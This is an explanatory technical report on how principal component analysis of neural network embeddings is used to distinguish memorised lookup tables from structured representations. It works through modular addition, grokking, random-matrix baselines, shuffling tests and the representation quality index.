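# Principal component analysis of learned embeddings as a test for memorisation and structured generalisation

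## Embeddings, lookup tables and principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Researchers apply it to a neural network's embeddings, the vectors of numbers that the network learns for its individual inputs, to judge whether the network has memorised its training examples one at a time or learned how its inputs relate to one another. Both solutions fit the training examples equally well, but their embeddings ought to differ. If a few directions account for most of the variation and the points form a recognisable shape such as a circle, the network has probably learned the relations. A shapeless cloud spread over many directions suggests that it has memorised the examples.

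### The embedding matrix

A neural network computes with numbers, so an input such as a word, a graph node or the symbol "7" must first become a list of numbers. An embedding layer does this with a table that has one row for each possible input. For input number i, the network reads row i, which is that input's embedding. The whole table, with n rows and d columns, is the embedding matrix. The *Embedding* documentation page for PyTorch, a widely used software library, calls the layer "a simple lookup table" and states that its initial values are random draws from a normal distribution. Training then adjusts the rows together with the network's other weights.

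At the start, therefore, the row for 7 is no more related to the row for 8 than to any other. In the experiments that began this line of work, Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) presented numbers to their networks as abstract symbols without decimal digits, so a network could learn about a symbol only from the equations in which it occurred.

Every embedding layer is a lookup table, even in a network that generalises perfectly, so the phrase "lookup table" causes some confusion here. *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, an online exercise in interpreting language models, describes their embeddings as "basically a massive lookup table" with a separate vector for each of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Yet its author found a lot of structure in these vectors. One direction tracks the number of characters in a token. The average difference between the vectors for countries and those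 for their capitals explains 18.58% of the variance for countries left out of the average, compared with 0.25% for a random vector.

This report distinguishes solutions by whether the rows of the embedding table relate to one another or are arbitrary. A *memorised lookup table* is a solution that stores an answer for each training case and gives the inputs vectors that carry no information about how the inputs relate. A *structured representation* is a set of embeddings whose positions encode relations among the inputs, so that the network can answer cases outside its training data.

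### Two ways to add modulo five

Modular addition is the standard task for telling the two apart. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must predict (a + b) mod p, the remainder when p divides their sum. With p = 5, for instance, 3 + 4 gives 7, which leaves 2. The complete task is a small table, and training on part of it amounts, as Power and colleagues remark, to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku:

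| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | ? | 4 |
| **1** | ? | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | ? | 4 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | 4 | ? | 1 | ? | 3 |

There are fifteen sums if a + b and b + a count as one. This table shows ten of them, which form the training set, and leaves out the other five. Training accuracy is the share of the ten that the network gets right, and held-out accuracy is the share of the five that it gets right.

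One solution is to store the ten training answers. The embeddings then only have to be different so that later layers can tell the inputs apart, and five random vectors would work. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but the network has no stored answer for 3 + 4. The entries for 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 don't help, although they have the same answer, and a guess has a one in five chance of being right. Power and colleagues observed this outcome with x³ + xy² + y (mod 97). Their networks fitted the training data but did not generalise within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

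The other solution places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the network places input a at the point (cos 2πka/p, sin 2πka/p), where the whole number k is the *frequency*, then adds the angles of the two inputs and reads the answer from the total. With p = 5 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Their angles add up to 504°, and subtracting a full turn of 360° leaves 144°, the angle of 2.

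A network can get the same result from the coordinates alone, using the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. The point for 3 is (−0.81, −0.59) and the point for 4 is (0.31, −0.95). The cosine of the total is (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the sine formula gives 0.59. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate c by the cosine of the angle between c and the total. Candidate 2 scores 1, candidates 1 and 3 score 0.31, and candidates 0 and 4 score −0.81.

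This procedure works the same way whether or not 3 + 4 was in the training set. The trained sums only have to determine where the five points go and how to combine them, and the model can then compute the missing entries in the table. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) make this argument more generally in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, for ordinary addition in a toy network that passes only the sum of the two embeddings to its later layers. Suppose the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same vector as those of 6 and 8. The later layers then receive identical input for 5 + 9 and 6 + 8. If they have learned to output 14 for 6 + 8, they must also output 14 for 5 + 9, even though 5 + 9 was not in the training set. With random embeddings, two different pairs almost never add up to the same vector, so learning one sum does not help with another.

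Zhong and colleagues point out that on a circle, the midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, although the pairs' vector sums do not coincide exactly. In the example, the midpoints for 0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 3 + 4 all fall on the line at 72°. A network that has linked this line to the answer 2 can get the third pair right after training on the first two.

### Finding the principal components

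A circle in two-dimensional embeddings can be found by plotting the rows. Embeddings usually have many more dimensions, and a circle may lie at any angle to the coordinate axes. *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA* (Musil, 2019), which studies 512-dimensional vectors for Czech words, explains that training starts from random values, so two runs of the same experiment can produce completely different spaces and no single coordinate has a fixed meaning. PCA avoids this problem by computing its axes from the points. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) defines the method as creating new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on.

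*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) reduces the calculation to subtracting the mean and finding the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. The four points (5, 4), (1, 0), (4, 1) and (2, 3) are enough to show it by hand.

1. Centre the rows. The mean of the four points is (3, 2), and subtracting it leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In general this turns the embedding matrix into a centred matrix X.
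2. Form the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / n. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and the others measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. Here both variances are (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.5, and the shared entry is (4 + 4 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 1.5.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v that C stretches without turning, so that Cv = λv. The factor λ is the eigenvalue. Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (4, 4), so λ₁ = 4; multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so λ₂ = 1.
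4. Project the centred points onto the eigenvectors, scaled to length one. Along the first component the four points sit at 2.83, −2.83, 0 and 0.

The variance of those four positions is (8 + 8) / 4 = 4, the same as λ₁. Every eigenvalue is the variance along its component, as *Learning with Covariance Matrices* (2026) restates. The sign of a component is arbitrary, since (−1, −1) could be used instead of (1, 1), so a plot may be mirrored from one run to the next without any change in what the network has learned.

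*Explained variance* is the share of the total variance that lies along the named components. For the first two components it is

(λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d).

For the four points, the first component explains 4/5 of the variance, or 80%. The first two explain 100%, because the points lie in a plane. Adding a third coordinate, with the values 1, 1, −1 and −1 in the order above, adds a third eigenvalue of 1, so the first two components then explain 5/6 of the variance, about 83%. Some software, including the Python library scikit-learn, divides by n − 1 instead of n in the second step, which changes every eigenvalue by the same factor and leaves the shares unchanged.

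### Effective dimension

Explained variance depends on how many components are counted, so a network whose embeddings form a neat pattern in four dimensions could score poorly on the first two. *Effective dimension* avoids this choice by summarising all the variance shares in one number. Liu (2026), in *Unigram toy model is surprisingly rich*, computes it for an embedding matrix by treating the shares p₁, p₂, … as probabilities, taking their entropy S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and raising e to that power. The result is m when m components split the variance equally, so it is 1 when one component holds all the variance. The four points in the plane, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, have an entropy of 0.50 and an effective dimension of 1.65. Adding the third coordinate raises the effective dimension to 2.38.

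Not all papers use the same formula for effective rank, and their values are comparable only if the formulas match. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) uses the entropy of a matrix's singular values, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the shares more equal, which raises the value for the four points in the plane from 1.65 to 1.89.

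A low effective dimension also does not determine the shape of the points. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, gives the example of a cigar-like ellipsoid that has an effective dimension of exactly 2 but looks nothing like a flat disc. A flattened ellipsoid, which does look like one, has an effective dimension of 2.5.

### From the projection to the solution

Researchers who use PCA as a test for memorisation look at the explained variance of the first few components, or the effective dimension, together with a plot of the embeddings along the first two components, each point labelled with its input. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (Baek, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prints the explained variance above the plot, so that a reader can see both how closely the points form a circle and how much of the variance lies outside the plot.

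Five points on a ring support modular addition only if their labels are in a suitable order. Counting order works, as does 0, 3, 1, 4, 2, which frequency k = 2 produces. The order 0, 1, 3, 2, 4 does not, although the ring looks the same without labels. Five labels have twelve distinct orders around a ring, ignoring rotations and reflections, and two of them work, so a random order would be suitable one time in six. With the 59 numbers that Zhong and colleagues used, chance is no longer a serious explanation.

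Even when the embeddings form no neat curve, labels may still vary along the principal components, as Musil's Czech embeddings show. A small classifier could predict a word's part of speech almost equally well from the embeddings of a translation network (94.69%) and from those of word2vec, a method that learns word vectors by predicting neighbouring words (95.01%). The translation network's first principal component had verbs at one end and nouns at the other, whereas in word2vec part of speech appeared only from the third component on. PCA thus shows whether a relation dominates the arrangement of the embeddings, but a relation can be present, and easy to recover by other means, without dominating it.

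Most of the evidence for the test comes from networks that were already known to generalise. Liu and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on modular addition. They plotted the first two principal components at several stages of training and saw structure emerge as the network began to generalise. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (Hwang and Park, 2026) found the same association in modular arithmetic, in predicting distances between the nodes of a graph, and in comparing people by attributes such as age and height, with geometry that matched the task in each case.

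These findings start from networks that generalise and describe the geometry of their embeddings. A researcher using the test makes the reverse inference, from the presence or absence of that geometry to the kind of solution, and this inference needs its own evidence. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to doubt it in both directions. Some networks solve modular addition with less circular embeddings, and one small network in the paper's own experiments began to generalise and then switched to memorising, with periodic embeddings.

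## What the components show for unrelated vectors and for related ones

In this section, "explained variance" means the share of the total variance captured by the first two components. A value of 25% can be strong evidence of structure or no evidence at all, depending on the size of the embedding matrix. To judge it, a researcher needs to know the explained variance expected from unrelated vectors and from each kind of structure, both of which can be found with short calculations. The running example is a matrix with n = 59 rows and d = 256 columns, with one row for each number in addition modulo 59.

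### Perpendicular vectors

Fifty-nine vectors of the same length r can all be perpendicular to one another in 256 dimensions. Every pair is then the same distance apart, r√2, so the arrangement carries no information about which inputs are related.

The eigenvalues are easiest to find from the Gram matrix G = XXᵀ, which holds the inner product of the centred embeddings for each pair of inputs. If v is an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue λ, then XXᵀ(Xv) = X(XᵀXv) = λ(Xv). The two matrices therefore have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and each corresponding eigenvector of G lists the inputs' positions along one component, up to scale.

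For the perpendicular vectors, centring leaves r²(1 − 1/n) on the diagonal of G and −r²/n everywhere else. When this matrix multiplies any list of 59 numbers that add up to zero, the −r²/n terms cancel and the result is the list multiplied by r². Such lists form a 58-dimensional space, so G has 58 eigenvalues equal to r². The remaining eigenvalue, for a list of equal numbers, is zero. The first two components explain 2/58 of the variance, or 3.4%, and the effective dimension is 58. Because the nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, which two components come first depends only on the software's arithmetic.

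### Random vectors

An untrained embedding matrix comes close to this case. Its entries are independent normal draws, so its rows have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two rows is typically about ±1/√256, or ±0.06. Together, these small chance alignments produce more variance in some directions than in others, and the first principal component is the direction with the most variance.

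The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on large random matrices, gives the size of the effect. For entries with variance 1, it puts the upper end of the eigenvalues of XᵀX at (√n + √d)². The eigenvalues add up to about nd, so the largest share is about

(√n + √d)² / (nd).

With n = 59 and d = 256 this is 560.8 / 15,104, or 3.7%. Doubling it for two components gives 7.4%.

That is slightly too high, because the largest eigenvalue of a finite matrix usually falls short of the upper end and the second falls further short. Ma (2012), in *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues*, gives a correction that works well even for small matrices. Centring uses up one row, which leaves 58, and Ma then subtracts a half from each dimension. The largest eigenvalue is approximately μ + σs, where

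μ = (√57.5 + √255.5)² = 555.4,

σ = (√57.5 + √255.5)(1/√57.5 + 1/√255.5)^(1/3) = 13.65,

and s is a random number from the Tracy–Widom distribution, whose mean is −1.21. The average largest eigenvalue is therefore 538.9, which is 3.6% of the total of 58 × 256. El Karoui (2008), in *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance*, shows that the same scaling holds jointly for the next few eigenvalues. The mean of s for the second is −3.26, which gives 510.9, or 3.4%. Together the two components explain about 7.1%.

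This value varies little by chance. The Tracy–Widom distribution has 95% of its mass below 0.98, so the first component of a random matrix of this size rarely explains more than 3.8% of the variance. Unrelated Gaussian vectors would practically never produce a plot with an explained variance of 12%, even though a plot of trained embeddings with that value may look like a failure to find structure.

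The same calculation for other sizes gives very different baselines:

| Inputs (n) | Dimensions (d) | Simple formula, doubled | With Ma's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 4,096 | 4% | 4% |
| 59 | 256 | 7% | 7% |
| 59 | 128 | 10% | 9% |
| 59 | 16 | 29% | 25% |
| 31 | 16 | 37% | 30% |

As d grows, random vectors become more nearly perpendicular and the baseline falls towards 2/(n − 1). With few dimensions, the vectors can vary in only a few directions, so the baseline is higher. At d = 2, the first two components explain 100% of the variance whatever the network has learned. An explained variance of 30% is what random vectors would give for 31 inputs in 16 dimensions, but four times what they would give for 59 inputs in 256 dimensions. The percentages that Baek and colleagues print above their plots of harmonic-loss networks also need to be compared with the random baseline.

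The effective dimension of random vectors is also below its maximum. When d is at least n, the entropy of the Marchenko–Pastur shares falls short of ln(n − 1) by about (n − 1)/(2d). In the example, the shortfall is 0.11, which lowers the effective dimension from 58 to about 52.

### Circles, lattices and attributes

Suppose instead that the network places the inputs on a circle of radius r and frequency k, in a plane of the 256-dimensional space. Over the 59 inputs, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance r²/2. Directions perpendicular to the plane have no variance, so two components explain 100% and the effective dimension is 2. This holds for every frequency k from 1 to 29. Frequencies 30 to 58 produce the same circles traversed in reverse.

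A network can also use several frequencies, each in its own plane. With m equally strong frequencies, there are 2m equal eigenvalues, and two components explain 1/m of the variance. For five frequencies, two components explain 20% of the variance, and the effective dimension is 10.

This case is closer than the single circle to what networks learn. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on addition modulo 59 with 128-dimensional embeddings and found that three to five of the 29 frequencies usually survived. If those were equally strong, two components would explain between 33% and 20% of the variance. No network in the experiments settled on one circle without intervention. When Ding and colleagues removed every frequency except the eventual strongest from the initial embeddings, some of the others reappeared and the network finished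 with four.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, offer a reason for using several frequencies. On one circle of 59 points, the correct answer scores 1 and the wrong answers on either side of it score cos(6.1°), or 0.994, which is almost the same. At another frequency, the same answers lie further apart. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of frequencies proportional to log n is enough for a comfortable margin between the correct answer and the wrong ones, and the number in their trained networks closely follows that growth.

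If two circles have the same variance, PCA can return any perpendicular directions in the four-dimensional space that contains them, so a plot of the first two components may mix the circles and resemble neither. Ding and colleagues found that PCA gave only "a loose approximation" of the circles they saw when they projected the embeddings onto each frequency directly.

Tasks without a cycle lead to other arrangements. If 25 inputs are the cells of a 5 × 5 lattice and their embeddings encode row and column as two coordinates, two components explain 100% of the variance. A network could also give each row and each column its own vector, with all ten mutually perpendicular and of equal length, and embed a cell as the sum of its row and column vectors. After centring, the row vectors and the column vectors each contribute four eigenvalues, all eight equal, so two components explain 25% of the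 variance. These embeddings show which cells share a row but not which rows are neighbours.

Binary attributes behave the same way. If 256 inputs cover every combination of eight yes-or-no attributes, and each attribute shifts the embedding by the same amount along its own direction, the eight nonzero eigenvalues are equal. Two components then explain only 25% of the variance, even though the attributes fully determine each embedding. The baseline for 256 random vectors in 256 dimensions is 3%.

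No single threshold can therefore separate memorised from structured embeddings. Perfectly regular arrangements can score 20% or 25%, while random vectors in a small matrix score 30%. Equal scores can also have different causes. One circle that holds a fifth of the variance, with random noise in all other directions, scores slightly above 20%, about the same as five clean circles. Effective dimension distinguishes the two cases, because it is about 40 for the noisy circle and 10 for the clean ones.

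### Why cyclic relations produce circles

In modular addition, all positions on the cycle are equivalent, so 3 is related to 7 in the same way as 10 is to 14. If the embeddings respect this symmetry, the inner product of two inputs' embeddings, which measures their similarity, depends only on the difference between the inputs. The entries of G are then c(a − b) for some function c, and each row is the row above it shifted by one place.

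Waves are eigenvectors of every matrix of this kind. To see this, multiply G by the list cos(2πkb/p) and write b = a − m:

Σ c(m) cos(2πk(a − m)/p) = cos(2πka/p) · Σ c(m) cos(2πkm/p) + sin(2πka/p) · Σ c(m) sin(2πkm/p).

Similarity is the same in both directions, c(m) = c(−m), so the terms of the last sum cancel in pairs. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

λₖ = Σ c(m) cos(2πkm/p).

The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, so each frequency gives two components with equal variance. Plotting the cosine wave against the sine wave produces a circle.

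With p = 5 there are two frequencies, and c has three values: the similarity of an input to itself, to a neighbour, and to an input two steps away.

| Similarity at 0, 1 and 2 steps | λ₁ | λ₂ | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.31, −0.81 | 2.50 | 0 | 100% |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.31 | 0.19 | 87% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The top row is a circle with frequency 1. In the bottom row the inputs are perpendicular, both frequencies are equally strong, and two components explain 2/(n − 1) of the variance, as before. The middle row is an intermediate case, where similarity between neighbours is enough to produce a ring.

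A circle and a set of perpendicular vectors are thus the two ends of one scale. For any odd p, superimposing all the circles at equal strength gives exactly the same geometry as perpendicular vectors after centring. For p = 59 there are 29 circles. If each has radius 1, the inner product of an input's vector with itself is 29. Its inner product with any other input's vector is −1/2, because the cosines of the 29 frequencies always sum to −1/2. The ratio is −1/58, the same as for centred perpendicular vectors.

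Ding and colleagues' networks moved along this scale during training. In the random initial embeddings, all 29 frequencies had roughly similar strength. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the network's weights at every step, then reduced most of them to almost zero. Without weight decay, all the frequencies remained and the network did not generalise. However, using every frequency does not prove memorisation. McCracken and colleagues describe one-layer networks, without a trainable embedding table, whose neurons together cover all the frequencies. That solution gives the largest possible margin between right and wrong answers.

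Cyclic relations in ordinary text also produce circles in this way. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) start from how often pairs of words occur near each other. For the names of months, this frequency depends mainly on how many months apart the two are. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec approximately encode the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of these co-occurrence rates, so this symmetry in the rates appears in the embeddings as pairs of waves.

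Karkada and colleagues find that the rates fall off roughly exponentially with distance, so the frequencies have unequal variance. In their formula, the variance of frequency j is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²j²), where σ sets how slowly the rates fall. Adding up the variances shows that on a long cycle the first circle can hold at most 6/π² of the total, about 61%, however large σ is. So the embeddings of a perfectly cyclic concept can have well over a third of their variance outside the plot.

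Measured values show the same tendency. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) reports eigenvalues for month embeddings computed from 17 million words of Wikipedia. The first circle had eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59, and the second had 0.88 and 0.76. The first circle therefore held 70% of the variance in these four components. The eigenvalues within each pair differ because real text is only approximately symmetric.

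### The circle and neural collapse

Research on classifiers suggests a different expectation for trained networks. Late in training, a classifier's last-layer weights and its average features for each class often form a regular simplex, a pattern known as *neural collapse*. With K classes, the simplex has K vectors of equal length in K − 1 dimensions, and the cosine between any two is −1/(K − 1), which separates the classes as evenly as possible.

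*Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) compares this prediction with networks trained on addition modulo 97. Neural collapse would produce a simplex in 96 dimensions, but the output weights and input embeddings of these networks lie on circles in two dimensions. The first two principal components would explain 2/96, or 2.1%, of the variance for an ideal simplex and 100% for an ideal circle. Perpendicular vectors also form a simplex after centring, so PCA cannot distinguish a network whose embeddings have spread out as evenly as possible from one that has given each input an arbitrary perpendicular vector.

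Tan and colleagues explain the preference for the circle as a trade-off between class separation and weight decay. The simplex separates the classes better and has the lower training loss, but its advantage in loss stays bounded however many classes there are, and is 0.236 in their example with K = 97. When the weight matrix is a product of two layers, weight decay on the layers amounts to penalising the sum of the product's singular values, which is √(K(K − 1)) = 96.5 for the simplex and √(2K) = 13.9 for the circle. The circle therefore has the lower total loss once the penalty's coefficient exceeds 0.236/82.6, or about 0.003, and this threshold falls in proportion to 1/K.

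The comparison covers only the two extremes, one circle and the simplex. For m equally strong circles, the sum of the singular values is √(2mK), which is 31.1 for five circles. This sum is larger for several circles than for one, but far smaller than for the simplex, and the networks of Ding and colleagues learned several circles. Tan and colleagues' derivation of the even spacing of the points starts from output weights that already lie in a plane, so it explains the shape within a plane better than the number of planes.

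### Explained variance ignores the labels

Every value so far depends only on where the points are, not on which input is at which point. Let Π be a matrix that reorders the rows of X. The reordered embeddings have the covariance (ΠX)ᵀ(ΠX)/n = XᵀΠᵀΠX/n = XᵀX/n, because ΠᵀΠ is the identity. All eigenvalues, the explained variance and the effective dimension therefore stay the same.

If a network placed the 59 numbers around a circle in random order, two components would still explain 100% of the variance. The numbers can be arranged around a circle in 58!/2 orders, about 10⁷⁸, and only 29 of these, one for each frequency, turn addition into adding angles. With almost any other order, the later layers would have to store the answers individually, as they would with random vectors.

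A researcher therefore needs one baseline for the numerical result and another for the plot. Shuffling can provide both if it destroys the relevant structure in each case.

### Shuffling the columns to test the number

The formula for random vectors assumes that all columns of the embedding matrix have equal variance, which training need not preserve. *Parallel analysis* obtains the baseline from the matrix itself. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) traces the idea to Horn in 1965 and the usual version to Buja and Eyuboglu in 1992. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) sets it out as an algorithm:

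1. Centre the matrix and compute its singular values.
2. Shuffle the entries of each column separately, so that every column keeps its values but the rows no longer belong together. Do this 19 times.
3. Compare the largest singular value of the real matrix with the largest from each shuffled matrix. If the real one exceeds all 19, accept the first component.
4. Repeat the comparison for the second component, the third and so on, and stop at the first failure.

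If the columns are unrelated, the real matrix is simply one of 20 equivalent matrices, and it comes first about one time in 20.

*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proves that the method finds sufficiently large components under two main conditions: the data must have many dimensions, and each component must extend over more than a few columns. Embeddings can violate the second condition. Suppose a circle occupies two columns and all the others are zero. Shuffling these columns scatters the points, but the variance stays in the same two columns, so the shuffled matrices also score 100% and the circle fails the test. Rotating the embeddings at random before shuffling solves this. The rotation leaves the principal components' variances unchanged but spreads the circle over all 256 columns, so the shuffled matrices score only about 10%.

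Very strong components cause a different problem, known as shadowing. Shuffling spreads a dominant component's variance over the whole matrix as if it were noise. This raises the level that weaker components must exceed, so the procedure may stop before it reaches a faint circle. A modified version removes each component it finds before testing the next.

A component that passes the shuffling test has more variance than unrelated columns would produce, but the extra variance need not come from a relation among the inputs. A single embedding much longer than the others can make a component pass, because shuffling spreads its large entries over many rows.

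### Shuffling the labels to test the picture

To test the plot of the components, the researcher keeps every point in place and reassigns the labels. This cannot change the explained variance, so the test needs a score that depends on the labels.

For example, Storan and colleagues' theory predicts where each month's embedding should lie on the circles in the first four components. They rotated the predicted circles to fit the actual ones as closely as possible, then took the cosine between each month's predicted and actual positions, which averaged 0.96. When they shuffled the month labels 500 times and repeated the fit each time, the average fell to 0.35, and 95% of the shuffles scored below 0.53. Shuffled labels still score above zero because the rotation is refitted to each shuffled order.

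A close match is less likely to arise by chance when there are more points. Storan and colleagues also compared how the language model Mistral Large 2 arranges 188 stars and constellations with their true positions on the celestial sphere. The cosine was 0.92, against 0.12 for shuffled labels. Embeddings computed from four astronomy books matched the sky much less closely, at 0.55, but this was still well above chance, since shuffled labels averaged 0.22 and 95% of shuffles scored below 0.32.

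For modular addition, *circularity*, a measure from Zhong and colleagues, can serve as the score. In the version that Ding and colleagues give, it is

cₖ = 2 |Σ xₐ e^(2πika/p)|² / (p Σ xₐ²),

where xₐ can be the position of input a along a principal component. It equals 1 if the positions form a pure wave of frequency k. With shuffled labels and p = 59 it averages 2/58, or 0.03, for a frequency chosen in advance. A researcher who tries all 29 frequencies and reports the best one should expect about 0.14 by chance, so every shuffle has to include the same search. Storan and colleagues took this precaution with the language model, repeating their search for the best-fitting directions on each shuffle.

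### Predicted values

For each arrangement, the random baseline in the table is the explained variance of the same number of Gaussian vectors in the same number of dimensions. The last column shows whether the positions match the labels better than they match shuffled labels.

| Arrangement | n | d | Explained variance | Random baseline | Effective dimension | Labels fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
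| Perpendicular vectors of equal length | 59 | 256 | 3.4% | 7% | 58 | No |
| Independent Gaussian vectors | 59 | 256 | 7% | 7% | 52 | No |
| Independent Gaussian vectors | 31 | 16 | 30% | 30% | 12 | No |
| One circle, labels at random | 59 | 256 | 100% | 7% | 2 | No |
| One circle, labels in a suitable order | 59 | 256 | 100% | 7% | 2 | Yes |
| Five equally strong frequencies | 59 | 256 | 20% | 7% | 10 | Yes |
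| 5 × 5 lattice, two coordinates | 25 | 256 | 100% | 13% | 2 | Yes |
| 5 × 5 lattice, separate row and column vectors | 25 | 256 | 25% | 13% | 8 | Yes |
| Eight equally weighted binary attributes | 256 | 256 | 25% | 3% | 8 | Yes |

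## How embeddings change when a network begins to generalise

Changes in embeddings are easy to follow in modular addition because the decisive change often comes late in training. A network can fit all its training sums within a thousand steps but fail on nearly all the held-out ones until thousands of steps later. Power and colleagues reported this delay in 2022 and called it *grokking*. Training accuracy is perfect throughout the delay, so it cannot show whether the network has found the rule. Liu and colleagues found a sign of generalisation in the principal components of the network's embeddings.

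### The plots that introduced the test

Liu and colleagues gave each of 53 numbers a 256-dimensional embedding and trained a transformer to add them modulo 53. They plotted the first two principal components at three stages:

| Training step | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | First two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Random scatter |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.1 | No visible structure |
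| 20,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | A circle |

t-SNE, a nonlinear method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, also showed no structure while the network was only memorising. Liu and colleagues tracked the effective dimension of the embeddings over 100 training runs as well, and found that it rose until the network generalised, then dropped sharply. Random vectors of this size have an effective dimension of about 47 out of a possible 52, so the rise was probably small and the drop is more informative.

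Later researchers, including Baek and colleagues and Hwang and Park, adopted this kind of plot. No method of reducing dimensions is certain to find a structure that exists, as Liu and colleagues note in the original paper, so a shapeless plot at 1,000 steps does not prove that the embeddings had no structure.

### How a parallelogram carries an answer to a new pair

Liu and colleagues' argument for why arranged embeddings help rests on their toy network for ordinary addition, whose later layers, the *decoder*, receive only the sum of the two input embeddings. Four embeddings form a parallelogram if

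E_a + E_b = E_m + E_n.

For example, let the embedding of each number k be Eₖ = (1 + 0.5k, 0.2k). Then E₅ + E₉ = (3.5, 1.0) + (5.5, 1.8) = (9.0, 2.8), and E₆ + E₈ = (4.0, 1.2) + (5.0, 1.6) gives the same vector, so a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 also answers 5 + 9 correctly. If E₉ were (2.0, 4.0) instead, the sum for 5 + 9 would be (5.5, 5.0), and learning 6 + 8 would not give the decoder the answer to 5 + 9.

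If a network fits its training data perfectly, two trained pairs that form a parallelogram must have the same answer, because the decoder receives the same input for both. The converse, that any two trained pairs with the same answer form a parallelogram, requires the stronger assumption that the decoder never gives the same output for two different vectors. Real decoders do not satisfy this assumption because they can map many different vectors to the same answer, which is how a network memorises with random embeddings.

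Parallelograms also imply further parallelograms. For example, with the numbers 0 to 5 and an ideal decoder, training on 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 gives E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃, and training on 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 gives E₁ + E₅ = E₂ + E₄. Adding the two equations and cancelling E₁ and E₄ leaves E₀ + E₅ = E₂ + E₃. The training set contains neither 0 + 5 nor 2 + 3, but a network that learns one of them will also get the other right. If the training set also includes 0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 3 + 3, its seven pairs, out of 21 possible, are enough to force all six embeddings to be evenly spaced along a line.

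### The representation quality index

Liu and colleagues turned this argument into a score, the *representation quality index*. It is the number of parallelograms that the embeddings form, up to a small tolerance, divided by the number that correct addition allows. For the numbers 0 to 3, addition allows three parallelograms, which pair 0 + 2 with 1 + 1, 0 + 3 with 1 + 2, and 1 + 3 with 2 + 2. If the four embeddings lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 3 and 4, only the embeddings for 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 have equal sums, so the index is 1/3. The index is 1 for evenly spaced embeddings and almost always 0 for random vectors.

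In two toy runs with two-dimensional embeddings, both networks reached a training accuracy of 1.0. The network with an index of 0.0 had a held-out accuracy of 0.1, while the one with an index of 0.6 had a held-out accuracy of 0.9. Accuracy can exceed the index because a held-out pair has to form only one parallelogram with a trained pair to be predicted correctly, and most sums have several possible parallelograms.

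The theory also predicts how much data a network needs. For the numbers 0 to 9, which form 55 pairs, both the theory and the trained networks showed a sudden change at about 40% of the pairs. Below that share, the embeddings rarely settled into an evenly spaced line. A rough count of equations gives the same answer. Such a line has only two free values, its starting point and its spacing, so the training set has to supply eight equations to constrain the ten embeddings. If k of the trained pairs share a sum, they supply k − 1 equations. At 40%, the training set has 22 pairs. If chosen at random, these cover between 13 and 14 different sums on average, so they supply just over eight equations.

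By the same count, the 40% figure is specific to this small table. The numbers 0 to 112 need 111 equations, and any 336 of their 6,441 pairs, about 5%, give at least that many, although some may be redundant. Actual networks need more than this minimum, but Hwang and Park's transformers generalised after training on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113.

One weakness of the index, Liu and colleagues point out, is that it measures ordinary distance between sums, whereas only the decoder determines which sums count as equal. In their toy version of modular addition, the decoder divided the plane into wedges, with one answer per wedge. Two sums can lie far apart within a wedge and still produce the same answer, so embeddings may work as parallelograms for the decoder without forming geometric parallelograms. The index can also fail in high dimensions. If the embeddings form an evenly spaced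 line in one dimension and are arbitrary in all the others, the index is close to 0, yet a decoder that uses only that one dimension generalises perfectly. PCA has the same problem if the arbitrary dimensions hold most of the variance.

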